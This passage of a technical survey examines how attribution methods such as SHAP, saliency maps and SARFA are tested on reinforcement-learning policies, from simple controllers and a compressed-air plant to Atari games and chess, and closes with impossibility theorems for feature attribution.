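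Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues measured the effect on less linear policies in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for six simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, and moving a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The policies had 8 to 27 inputs and 2 to 8 actions. They explained 1,000 states per task with KernelSHAP, using 1 to 1,000 background states. They either picked the background states at random from recorded episodes or used the centres of clusters in the recorded data.

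When background states were chosen at random, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of background states. Choosing them by clustering gave smaller errors. In units of an action's standard deviation, the fitted curves give an error for the swimmer of about 0.063 with 20 random states and about 0.013 with 20 cluster centres. For the ant, the errors are 0.062 and 0.033. The researchers recommend clustering and consider as few as five background states adequate, but their standard was lenient because they only required the error to be well below the typical spread of the Shapley values.

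The regulator helps to explain the advantage of clustering. A single cluster centre is the average of the background. Only this average matters for a linear policy, but the cost-to-go also depends on the background's spread, which a single centre leaves out. One centre was not enough for the six trained policies, whose fitted errors at N = 1 range from 0.12 to 0.54. These errors suggest that the policies are clearly nonlinear.

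Engelhardt and colleagues used the KernelSHAP results with 1,000 background states as their reference, so they tested whether the results converge as the number of background states grows. This test would not detect a bias shared by the small and large samples, such as one caused by a poor choice of episodes.

### Important for the action or for the return

In a second experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether inputs with large Shapley values matter for performance. They averaged the absolute Shapley values for each input, adjusting for the different ranges of the actions. Then they hid one input at a time by replacing it with its average value, and ran the policy for 100 episodes. A correlation near −1 between Shapley value and return would mean the return falls furthest when the inputs with the largest Shapley values are hidden.

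| Task | Inputs | Correlation between importance and remaining return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.829 |
| Walker | 17 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 |
| Cheetah | 17 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 |

The hopper did badly whichever input was missing, so its return couldn't be used to rank the inputs. This was partly because the policy had been trained only with all its inputs. Most new policies trained without one input from the start reached returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the policy with all the inputs. Averages also hid some of the effects. Without the angle of its front tip, the swimmer had either very good or very bad episodes, depending on whether it guessed correctly which side the tip was on.

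A weak correlation doesn't show that the Shapley values are wrong, because in Beechey and colleagues' terms the values explain behaviour and the experiment measures an outcome.

For the double integrator with gain (1, 1.732), we can calculate attributions for both, and for the predicted cost-to-go as well. Suppose again that a second, motorless cart sits beside the first and that its velocity also adds to the cost. At (2, −1), with the second cart moving at 2 m/s and zeros in place of missing inputs, the Shapley values are:

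| What is explained | Position | Velocity | Second cart's velocity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the force | −2 | +1.732 | 0 | −0.268 |
| Prediction: the cost-to-go | +4.928 | −0.268 | +2 | 6.660 |
| Outcome: extra cost per second | −0.536 | +0.464 | 0 | −0.072 |

The outcome attribution measures the extra cost when the policy loses some of its inputs for a very short time and then gets them back. This cost accumulates at the rate (u − u*)², where u is the applied force and u* is the optimal force of −0.268. With no inputs the force is zero, which is close to optimal, so the rate is 0.072. The rate rises to 3 with position alone, which gives a force of −2, and to 4 with velocity alone, which gives a force of +1.732. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, adding position lowers the extra cost and adding velocity raises it, although the controller needs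 both readings.

An attribution method could score perfectly on any one row of the table and badly on the other two. The conditional version that Beechey and colleagues prefer would give different numbers.

Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against interpreting sudden changes in Shapley values over time as changes in importance. In the swimmer, the contribution of one velocity input jumps whenever the action it helps determine jumps. Even with a fixed gain, the contribution of the cart's position changes sign each time the cart crosses the target.

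### Physical expectation in a compressed-air plant

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to run the compressors that supply air to a tool factory. The plant has three 30-kilowatt compressors, one fixed-speed and two variable-speed, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The policy receives the pressure, a forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. In a simulation of one representative day, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's existing controller.

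The researchers examined the policy using perturbations, gradients and Shapley values. In the perturbation test, they fixed the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand step by step. At lower pressures, the policy increased its output as demand rose. The increase was smooth with one compressor, but with three it included jumps as more compressors switched on. The researchers averaged the absolute gradients over 800 random states and computed Shapley values for 120 states, using 1,024 background states.

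Both the gradients and the Shapley values ranked pressure first in every set-up and usually ranked the first forecast value second. The exception was the set-up with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where the Shapley values ranked one compressor's level above the forecast and the gradients did not. Bezold and colleagues regard the overall agreement as strong evidence that pressure and the forecast govern the policy, and note that this makes physical sense.

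Their standard is plausibility. Like the robotic-lever study, this one has no reference attribution. The simulator's equation for the tank gives an idea of what one might look like. If V is the storage volume, Δt the time step, p the pressure and p_ref the desired pressure, the compressor flow that reaches p_ref in one step is

flow = demand + (V/Δt) · (p_ref/p − 1)

With 5 cubic metres and a step of 5 seconds, V/Δt is 1 m³/s. Suppose the desired pressure is 8 bar, the actual pressure is 7.9 bar and the forecast demand is 0.05 m³/s. The demand then contributes 0.05 m³/s and the low pressure 0.013 m³/s. The two would contribute equally if the pressure were about 0.4 bar too low. Which input ranks first on average therefore depends on how widely each one varies across the test states. Ranking the forecast first would have been just as easy to defend on physical grounds.

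This is only a law for holding the pressure steady and may not be optimal for the policy's reward. The published reward formula penalizes energy use, excess switching and pressure above the reference, but not pressure below it. A policy that switched everything off would get the highest reward, so the training presumably included some other condition. Deriving the optimal controller would require knowing that condition.

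The analysis also explains the sum of the compressor commands, so a reading that causes the policy to raise one compressor's command by 0.3 and lower another's by 0.3 has a Shapley value of zero. This could be one reason the compressor levels looked unimportant. The network also has a recurrent memory, which an attribution to the current inputs doesn't cover.

Bezold and colleagues repeated the Shapley analysis on a policy trained for only five iterations, in the set-up that had produced the exception. The level of compressor 1 now ranked first, ahead of pressure. They conclude that explanations are informative only if the policy is reasonably competent. That is true for someone who wants to learn how to run the plant, but for someone checking what a network computes, an odd attribution may correctly describe a poorly trained network. Compressor 1 also ranked unexpectedly high for the fully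 trained policy, which may have retained this dependence from early training. Changing that compressor's reading while holding the others fixed, and recording each command separately, would help test this.

### Explaining a controller by its apparent costs

Inverse optimal control asks a different question about a controller: which costs would make it the best choice? For the double integrator, we can run the Riccati equation backwards. If the gain is (k₁, k₂) and the weight on force is 1, the weights on position and velocity are

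q₁ = k₁² and q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁

Several gains from earlier sections, and one new one, give:

| Controller | Gain | Position weight | Velocity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for weights of 1 and 1 | (1, 1.732) | 1 | 1 |
| Costs 1 per cent more | (1.15, 2.05) | 1.32 | 1.90 |
| Stable but oscillating | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Uses velocity only | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uses position only and is unstable | (−0.25, 0) | 0.06 | 0.5 |

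The calculation recovers the true weights when the controller is exactly optimal, but it is sensitive to small errors. The second controller performs almost as well as the first, but its apparent weight on velocity is nearly twice as large. The third has a negative weight, so no sensible cost of this kind makes it optimal. The last one has positive weights but pushes the cart away from the target, so positive weights don't prove that a controller is optimal. The implied cost-to-go must also never be negative, and for this controller it is negative at some states.

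Even an exact gain doesn't determine the costs completely. Doubling all three weights leaves the gain unchanged, so only their ratios can be recovered. Adding a multiple of position times velocity to the running cost doesn't change the gain either, because the total of this term over a run that ends at the target depends only on where the cart started.

Cost weights should not serve as reference attributions for the inputs. If the cost weight on velocity is zero, the optimal gain is (1, 1.414), so the force is still more sensitive to velocity than to position, because the controller uses velocity to keep the cart from overshooting. The weights are informative for the velocity-only controller, whose position weight of zero correctly reflects that it does not drive the cart to the target.

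### Attribution to training runs

Attribution methods can also estimate how much each recorded run, or trajectory, in the training data influenced the final policy. The direct check is to leave out one run, retrain and measure how much the policy changes. Influence scores estimate this change without retraining.

Suppose we fit a policy u = −kx by least squares to ten equally informative runs, nine produced by a gain of 0.6 and one by a gain of 1.6. The fit gives k = 0.7. The standard influence score predicts that leaving out the unusual run will lower k by 0.09, and retraining lowers it by 0.10. For leaving out any one of the other runs, the predicted change is +0.010 and the actual change is +0.011. The predicted and actual changes correlate perfectly, although every prediction is about 10 per cent too small. A high correlation therefore supports a ranking of the runs but is weak evidence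 about the size of their effects.

The value of a run also depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose the system is xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ and a run follows the known controller uₜ = −kxₜ without noise. A program that imitates the controller can learn k from a single step. A program that first estimates a and b can't separate them, because the force is always proportional to the state and the run determines only a − bk. A run with random forces is much more useful to the second program, but the first would learn from it that the force doesn't depend on the state.

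### A direct test against an optimal gain

The studies by van Zijl, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, Engelhardt and colleagues, and Bezold and colleagues don't score attributions against an optimal gain, so they don't show how far each input's attribution is from the correct one or whether another method would have come closer.

The Delft autopilot would be a reasonable candidate for such a test. Its elevator network is rewarded only for keeping the next pitch rate close to the commanded one, and moving the elevator costs nothing. Near one flight condition, the next pitch rate is approximately a·x + bδ, where x is the aircraft's state, a is a list of constants, δ is the elevator angle and b is the elevator's effect in one time step. If the elevator responds immediately and stays within its limits, the optimal law makes the error zero at every step:

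δ = (q_ref − a·x)/b

The autopilot already estimates a and b while it flies, so the optimal gain could be calculated from them. But van Zijl's average slope for the commanded pitch rate was −0.746, which would be optimal only if one degree of elevator changed the pitch rate by 1.34 degrees per second within 0.02 seconds, and that is implausible for a business jet. The trained policy was probably far from the optimum of its own reward, and scoring the attributions against the optimal gain would have counted the difference as an error in the attribution method.

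The network's own slopes would separate the two errors. At zero input, the slope for input i is

s · Σ vₕwₕᵢ, summed over the ten hidden units

where wₕᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit h, vₕ is the weight from that unit to the output, and s is the output's scale. The difference between this number and the optimal slope is the policy's error. The difference between it and the slope of the Shapley values is the attribution's error, as long as the flight stays in the range where the network is nearly linear.

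## Experiments on game-playing policies

Nobody can calculate an optimal gain for Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man to compare a policy with, as one could in principle for the Delft autopilot. In a game, the experimenter knows the rules, the score and, with access to the program, the position of every object. For some board positions, the experimenter also knows the best move. This is less information than a known controller provides, because an attribution depends on what the policy would do with other inputs, and a best move is the right output for only one input. For the cart, the equivalent would be knowing that the force at (2, −1) should be −0.268 without knowing the gain. The optimal law gives that force, but so does a law that multiplies position by −0.134 and doesn't use velocity.

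Many games don't have a single best action. A Pong paddle can return the ball from several positions, so two agents can win every point with different strategies. The inputs are also harder to handle. An Atari agent typically receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Even a tester who knows where the ball is has to decide how to combine the attributions of the ball's pixels.

### Claims read off heat maps

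Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers had concluded from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took a salient region to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further evidence, and for one of these the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver and mistaken it for an enemy.

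Atrey and colleagues proposed that each claim state which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. A tester can then change the game and predict how the saliency map should change. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object. The game draws the altered scene itself, so the picture follows the game's rules, whereas attribution methods that blur or mask pixels produce pictures the game would never draw.

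Researchers trained agents on two games and tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. The tunnel was salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, it became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original saliency pattern.

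Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent may have been using the score as a guide to a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the displayed score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier, and the size of the loss depended on the change. But the score's saliency over time was almost the same as in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

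The third claim, that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies in Amidar, was based on enemies looking more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was −0.275 for one enemy, +0.119 for another and close to zero for the other three. (The paper gives −0.298 for one of those three, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, is consistent with −0.030.) When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.063 and +0.039.

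Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but don't explain its behaviour by themselves. Their results support this, but they don't show that the maps were unfaithful. In Amidar, the drop in reward shows that the displayed score affected the agent's play, so the maps correctly highlighted it. The mistake was to infer from the map what the agent did with the score. The Breakout test relies on the assumption that a trained agent should treat a tunnel on the left like one on the right. If an agent had learned about tunnels in only one place, a faithful map would change when the tunnel moved. The experiment measured the tunnel's saliency but not whether the agent still aimed at it, so the results could reflect either a fault in the map or a limitation of the agent.

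*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) describes a successful exploratory use of saliency maps in debugging. The researchers were developing an agent for the submarine game Seaquest that scored well despite errors in its network. Saliency maps for the part of the network that estimates the state's value looked strong but chaotic, so the researchers checked the code for that part. They found two programming errors, one in how they had linked a layer and one in how they had merged two streams.

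Later studies have tried to rely less on human observers, either by scoring the maps automatically or by planning the behavioural test together with the map.

### Chess pieces marked by experts

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, applied attribution to chess, where the inputs can be pieces instead of pixels. Their method, SARFA, removes one piece at a time and asks the chess engine to score the legal moves again. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one, so that a move with score Q gets a share of e^Q divided by the sum of e^Q over all moves. For each removed piece it then computes two quantities:

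- Δp, the fall in the chosen move's share
- K = 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the other moves' shares change relative to one another

The piece's saliency is 2KΔp/(K + Δp), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Suppose the chosen move has a score of 4 and 20 other moves each have a score of 0:

| Piece removed | Effect on the scores | Fall in the chosen move's score | SARFA saliency |
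|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | All moves fall by 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | Chosen move falls by 4 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Pawn | One other move rises by 5 | 0 | 0.37 |

The queen makes every move better, so it doesn't explain why the engine chose this one, and SARFA gives it no credit. A method that uses the fall in the chosen move's score would give it some. The pawn is harder to judge, because without it the engine would have played the other move. Puri and colleagues regard such a piece as irrelevant, and the factor K lowers the pawn's saliency from 0.65 to 0.37, but someone who asks why the engine preferred one move to the other might well want the pawn to count.

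To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece has a higher saliency than a randomly chosen unmarked one. SARFA scored 0.92, better than two earlier methods, and still scored 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position.

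The experts' marks are a form of task ground truth. They record what people think the move depends on, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) points out that agreement with human reasoning is different from fidelity to the agent's reasoning. The engine in these tests was Stockfish 10, which combines a heuristic evaluation of positions with a search through future moves. Each puzzle has only one solution, so the engine and the experts probably rely on a similar tactic. But the engine's search may depend on a piece that rules out a defence no expert considered, and a faithful method would score lower for highlighting that piece.

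The test also lacks a control that ignores the engine. A rule that always highlighted the moving piece, the piece it attacks and the opposing king might score fairly well, and its score would show how much of the 0.92 requires access to the engine.

Chess endgames would allow a stricter test. Published tables give the result of perfect play for endgame positions with up to seven pieces, so a tester could remove a piece and look up how the outcome of each move changes. That would provide a reference attribution for perfect play, although a trained network could still find the perfect move in some other way. Removing pieces can't show that an empty square matters, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge. The test also couldn't cover kings, because a position without one is illegal.

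Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 also attempted 15 puzzles. They solved 57 per cent without a saliency map, 72 per cent with SARFA's maps, and 41 and 25 per cent with maps from the two earlier methods. The paper's text describes the method that produced the 25 per cent result as marginally better than no map, which contradicts the paper's table. These results measure how well a map works as a hint. A map that correctly showed how much the engine's evaluation depends on the queen would be a bad hint if the queen had nothing to do with the solution.

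### Explaining an action or a value

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game, without human judges. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the return Q(s, a) for each action a in state s and choose the action with the highest estimate.

The first was the weight-randomisation test, and most of the methods gave clearly different maps once the weights were random. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, the method that Greydanus and colleagues had used for their saliency videos of Atari agents. It blurs a small circle of the picture and measures the change in all the outputs together:

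S = ½ · Σ [Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)]², summed over all actions a

where s′ is the blurred picture. Randomising the output layer changed its maps much less than those of Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers a patch of the picture and records the change in the chosen action's value. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Replacing the blur with a black circle made little difference. Replacing the formula with the change in the chosen action's value greatly increased the dependence on the output layer.

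The formula points to a possible reason. Let Δh be the change that the blur causes in the last hidden layer. If the output weights are random and independent with mean zero, the average of S is proportional to the squared length of Δh. The map then shows how strongly each region disturbs the hidden layer, and a trained output layer may give a similar picture. For a single action, the change is a weighted sum of the entries of Δh, which averages to zero when the weights are random, so little of the original pattern remains.

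LIME's maps stayed similar when the weights changed, as measured by a score that compares edges, but this probably doesn't mean LIME failed. It divides the picture into the same patches whatever the weights are, so the patch boundaries alone keep that score high.

The second test measured fidelity by insertion. It starts with a completely blacked-out or randomised picture and restores 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the network's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues ran the test on two outputs. One was Q(s, a) for the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the state is. The other was the advantage, Q(s, a) minus the average over all actions, which reflects how much better this action is than the alternatives. These are some of the results for blacked-out pictures:

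| Game | State value: Occlusion | State value: SARFA | State value: random map | Advantage: Occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

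Occlusion did better than SARFA on the state value in every game, and SARFA did better on the advantage. In the chess example, the queen changes every move's score by the same amount, so it affects the value but not the choice of move. Likewise, the motorless second cart in the regulator affects the cost-to-go but not the force. A tester who uses Q(s, a) as the target without separating the value from the advantage may explain the state's value instead of the choice of action.

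Huber and colleagues illustrate the difference with the displayed score in Ms. Pac-Man. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score, while maps from the other methods often did. They note, correctly, that a player doesn't need to know the score to choose the right move, but a network may still use it. In Amidar, changing the displayed score changed how the agent played.

The absolute rankings are less reliable, partly because Occlusion and SARFA covered parts of the picture with black when they made these maps, and the test also started from a black picture. When the test started from random pixels instead, both did worse than a random map on the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man. Switching Occlusion from black to grey raised its state-value score from 0.54 to 2.98 in the random-pixel test and lowered it from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black one. Huber and colleagues had also tuned every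 method's settings on the insertion score. They conclude that each map can only be used to answer a narrower question than "what mattered for this decision?", and that researchers should state which question they are asking.

### Pong and CoinRun

In both of these games, agents have found strategies that earn full reward during training but differ from the one the designers intended. The computer opponent in Pong follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues reported in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that Pong agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

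A simplified version shows what this does to a benchmark. Measure heights from the middle of the screen, and suppose the ball is at 10, the opponent's paddle at 9 and the agent's paddle at 4. The agent moves up if its output is positive and down if it is negative. With a reference input of zero, the contributions are:

| Policy | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Own paddle | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
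| Ball minus own paddle | +10 | 0 | −4 | +6 |
| Opponent's paddle minus own paddle | 0 | +9 | −4 | +5 |

Both policies move up. A benchmark built on the intended strategy would use the first row as its reference attribution, so a faithful attribution of the second policy would be marked wrong on two of the three inputs. A method that highlighted the ball because it is small, bright and moving would score higher. The policies' outputs differ if the opponent's paddle is frozen and the ball then drops to −5. The first policy's output becomes −9 and the second's stays at +5, so the second agent moves the wrong way.

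CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues describe agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. For these agents, the coin contributes little or nothing to the choice to move right, as with the cart that learned to apply a constant force on a constant slope. A benchmark that requires attributions to highlight the coin would again mark a faithful attribution as wrong.

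The same network could still use the coin in its value estimate. During training, a visible coin meant that the reward was close, so responding to it would help the network predict returns. A saliency map of the value estimate could then correctly highlight the coin, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the agent was heading for it.

In both games, the tester needs to change the suspected cue and the intended cue separately before deciding what the reference attribution should be. Saliency maps alone can't provide the evidence for this decision, because they are being tested.

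### Different actions, same reward

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a more general objection. Most attribution methods look for the inputs that determine the policy's action, an approach the paper calls action matching. But training rewards the agent for results, and different actions can have the same result. If a car can avoid a collision by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15, the difference may not matter, and an explanation that accounts for it may include irrelevant inputs. Conversely, action matching could give the same explanation for an agent that moves right to catch a ball and another that moves right to avoid a different ball.

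Their alternative trains a second network to hide as much of the picture as possible while the original policy still earns the same reward from what remains visible. They compared it with a version that preserves the policy's action instead, using a simulated car rewarded for speed and for staying on the right side of its lane. The action-preserving version highlighted all three lane lines (white on the left, yellow in the middle and white on the right), while the reward-preserving version mostly highlighted only the right-hand line.

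Yang and colleagues then removed the lines from the simulator one at a time. The policy drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left one and much worse without the right one. This supports the claim that the yellow line matters little for the reward, but it doesn't show that the policy ignores the line. When the researchers added more yellow lines, actions based on the masked pictures came closer to the policy's original actions, and when they removed the yellow line, the match got worse. They take this as a sign that the explanation overfits. It could equally mean that the line has a small effect on the steering, in which case an attribution of the action should include it.

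On the regulator, the penalty for a brief error grows with the square of the error, so a reading that contributes a tenth as much to the force as another has only a hundredth of the effect on the penalty. A method based only on reward will drop the smaller contribution much sooner, although the controller uses both readings.

In another test, they retrained the policy on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-matching method still highlighted the line when it was present. They argue that the new policy can't depend on a line that was absent from its training. But a network can respond to an unfamiliar object, and this one was never trained to ignore the line. Measuring how much the steering changes when the line appears would show whether the policy responds to it.

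Rare rewards are a particular problem for reward matching. The main version compares only immediate rewards, which are non-zero in just 1.36 per cent of steps in Pong. On most of the other steps, hiding the entire picture would leave the immediate reward unchanged. Yang and colleagues offer a version that compares rewards over several steps, which reduces the problem if the period is long enough.

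The argument therefore supports choosing the attribution target deliberately, but it is only a weak reason to reject attributions of actions. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, action matching explains behaviour, while reward matching explains outcomes. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps users predict what the agent will do, and suggest using it alongside reward matching.

*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests an attribution by how well it predicts the agent's action. Each part of the picture votes for the action it supports most, and the score is how often the winning action is the agent's own. No person has to interpret the attribution, but only the parts that the agent can soon reach get a full vote. Chen, Wang and colleagues added this rule because some attribution maps gave high values to food and ghosts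 far from Pac-Man, which conflicted with their knowledge of the game. If the network does respond to distant ghosts, the rule hides that, and some of the predictive success may come from the rule instead of the attribution.

### Saliency tracked during training

Most of this work examines trained agents, but Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured saliency repeatedly during training. They summed the saliency of the pixels in each object, averaged it over a fixed set of pictures and expressed it relative to the other objects. Since the pictures and the attribution method stay the same, any change in these numbers must come from the network's weights. This rules out one common artefact, in which an object is salient only because it has sharp edges, but it doesn't show that the numbers are right at any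 given point in training.

Researchers trained agents with four learning algorithms on four Atari games. In Breakout, saliency first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' rewards had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of saliency later rose to about 60 per cent for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict returns, but stayed near 20 per cent for A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly.

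If the DQN and QR-DQN agents depend on the bricks, as these numbers suggest, changing the bricks' colour should harm them more than the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers tested this, the DQN and QR-DQN agents' rewards fell almost to zero, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This evidence is better than that for most of the claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey, because the prediction could have failed and the test included a control. The result confirms a difference between the groups of agents, but not the figure of 60 per cent.

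Beylier and colleagues also built their own versions of Pong, which come closer to a system with a known answer because the experimenters chose the reward. One version had a second ball that never earned or lost points. A benchmark based on the reward would treat that ball as irrelevant, but the agents' saliency maps still gave it some weight. The researchers then ran 100 trials per agent in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and they still sometimes played the worthless one. The maps reflected a habit that didn't help earn reward, so scoring them against the reward would have counted a correct finding as an error.

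In these games, saliency also shifted to the opponent's paddle before it shifted to the agent's own. This is consistent with the shortcut described above but isn't evidence for it, because an agent might also use the opponent's position to place its shots, and the trials tested only the choice between balls.

The last experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press one of four buttons. The policy received a picture and readings from the arm's joints and muscles, and it gave more weight to the arm readings. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. When they trained other agents with buttons that moved, the buttons were significantly more salient. But those agents performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so the difference in saliency may partly reflect poor training. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones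 would directly test whether they had memorised the positions.

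## Why success on simple controllers may not carry over to large networks

A method can score perfectly on a controller with a handful of inputs but give misleading attributions for a policy with thousands, like those of the Atari agents. This has been proved for some questions.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what can be learned from an attribution about how a network behaves near the input being explained. For example, would the cart's motor push harder to the left if the cart were slightly farther to the right? The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and the interventional version of Shapley values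 have both properties.

A one-dimensional example illustrates the idea of the proof. Four policies all brake with a force of −1.732 times velocity, but each responds to position along a different curve, made of straight lines between the points in the table. The cart is at 2 metres, and the reference input is the target.

| Policy | Force from position at 0 m | At 1.5 m | At 2 m | At 2.5 m | Slope near 2 m | Attribution of position |
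|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | +1 | −2 |
| C | −4 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | +2 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Under completeness and linearity, the attribution must equal the curve's height at 2 metres minus its height at the target. The calculation doesn't use the slope near the cart. Policies A, B and D therefore get the same attribution, although moving the cart to the right strengthens the push under A, weakens it under B and leaves it unchanged under D. Policies A and C are identical between 1.5 and 2.5 metres but get opposite attributions. C is a bad controller because it pushes a cart off its target. The other three would bring the cart to rest if their forces also pointed towards the target everywhere else.

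Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a hypothesis test in which someone sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the slope is negative. Since A and B have the same attributions, any decision rule answers "negative" with the same probability q for both. It is then right with probability q on A and 1 − q on B. These add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. In general, if specificity and sensitivity are each the probability of a correct answer on the least favourable network, they add up to at most 1 for any such test.

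The theorem assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight lines outside it. Changing the slope of a line outside the neighbourhood can then produce any attribution without changing the behaviour inside it. Moderately sized networks of rectified linear units satisfy the second assumption.

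This is a worst case, and trained networks may not resemble B or D. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case, the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for the slope at least a quarter of the time. The proof requires background data with mean zero, a condition missing from the statement. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output and if changing it would affect the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

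Part of the failure on the first question comes from the experiment's assumption that a positive attribution means raising the input raises the output. On the regulator at (2, −1), velocity contributes +1.732 because it is below its reference value of zero, but a higher velocity lowers the force. The tabular inputs were centred on zero, so with a zero reference this assumption would be wrong about half the time even on a linear model with symmetric data. Setting the reference at each input's minimum avoids the problem, and integrated gradients generally did better with it. The theorem doesn't depend on this assumption, because it covers every decision rule.

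### Why the regulator gives no warning

If the tester knows that the policy is linear, dividing each contribution by the distance from the reference gives the exact slope. The class of linear policies contains no curves like B or D, so the theorem's second assumption fails, and a perfect score on a linear controller doesn't contradict the theorem.

A perfect score on a nonlinear policy wouldn't contradict it either, if the score measures contribution. The attribution of −2 for policy B correctly describes the difference between a cart at 2 metres and a cart on the target, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict what happens at 2.1 metres. The same mistake is already possible with the clipped cart at (4, −1), where position contributes to the force but a small change in position has no effect.

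A tester can answer such questions correctly from the gradient if the neighbourhood is small enough, but how small depends on the network. For larger neighbourhoods, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on many nearby inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the tester wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05 with 90 per cent probability. By their formula, five evaluations are enough if one input variable changes, but roughly 20,000 are needed if ten change together.

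### What small controllers leave out

Errors too small to notice on the cart can dominate when there are many inputs. Suppose that, at (2, −1), a method gives the two real inputs their correct contributions but gives every inert input a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Ten inert inputs would together receive about 2 per cent of the total credit, and as many inert inputs as an Atari agent has inputs would receive about 98 per cent.

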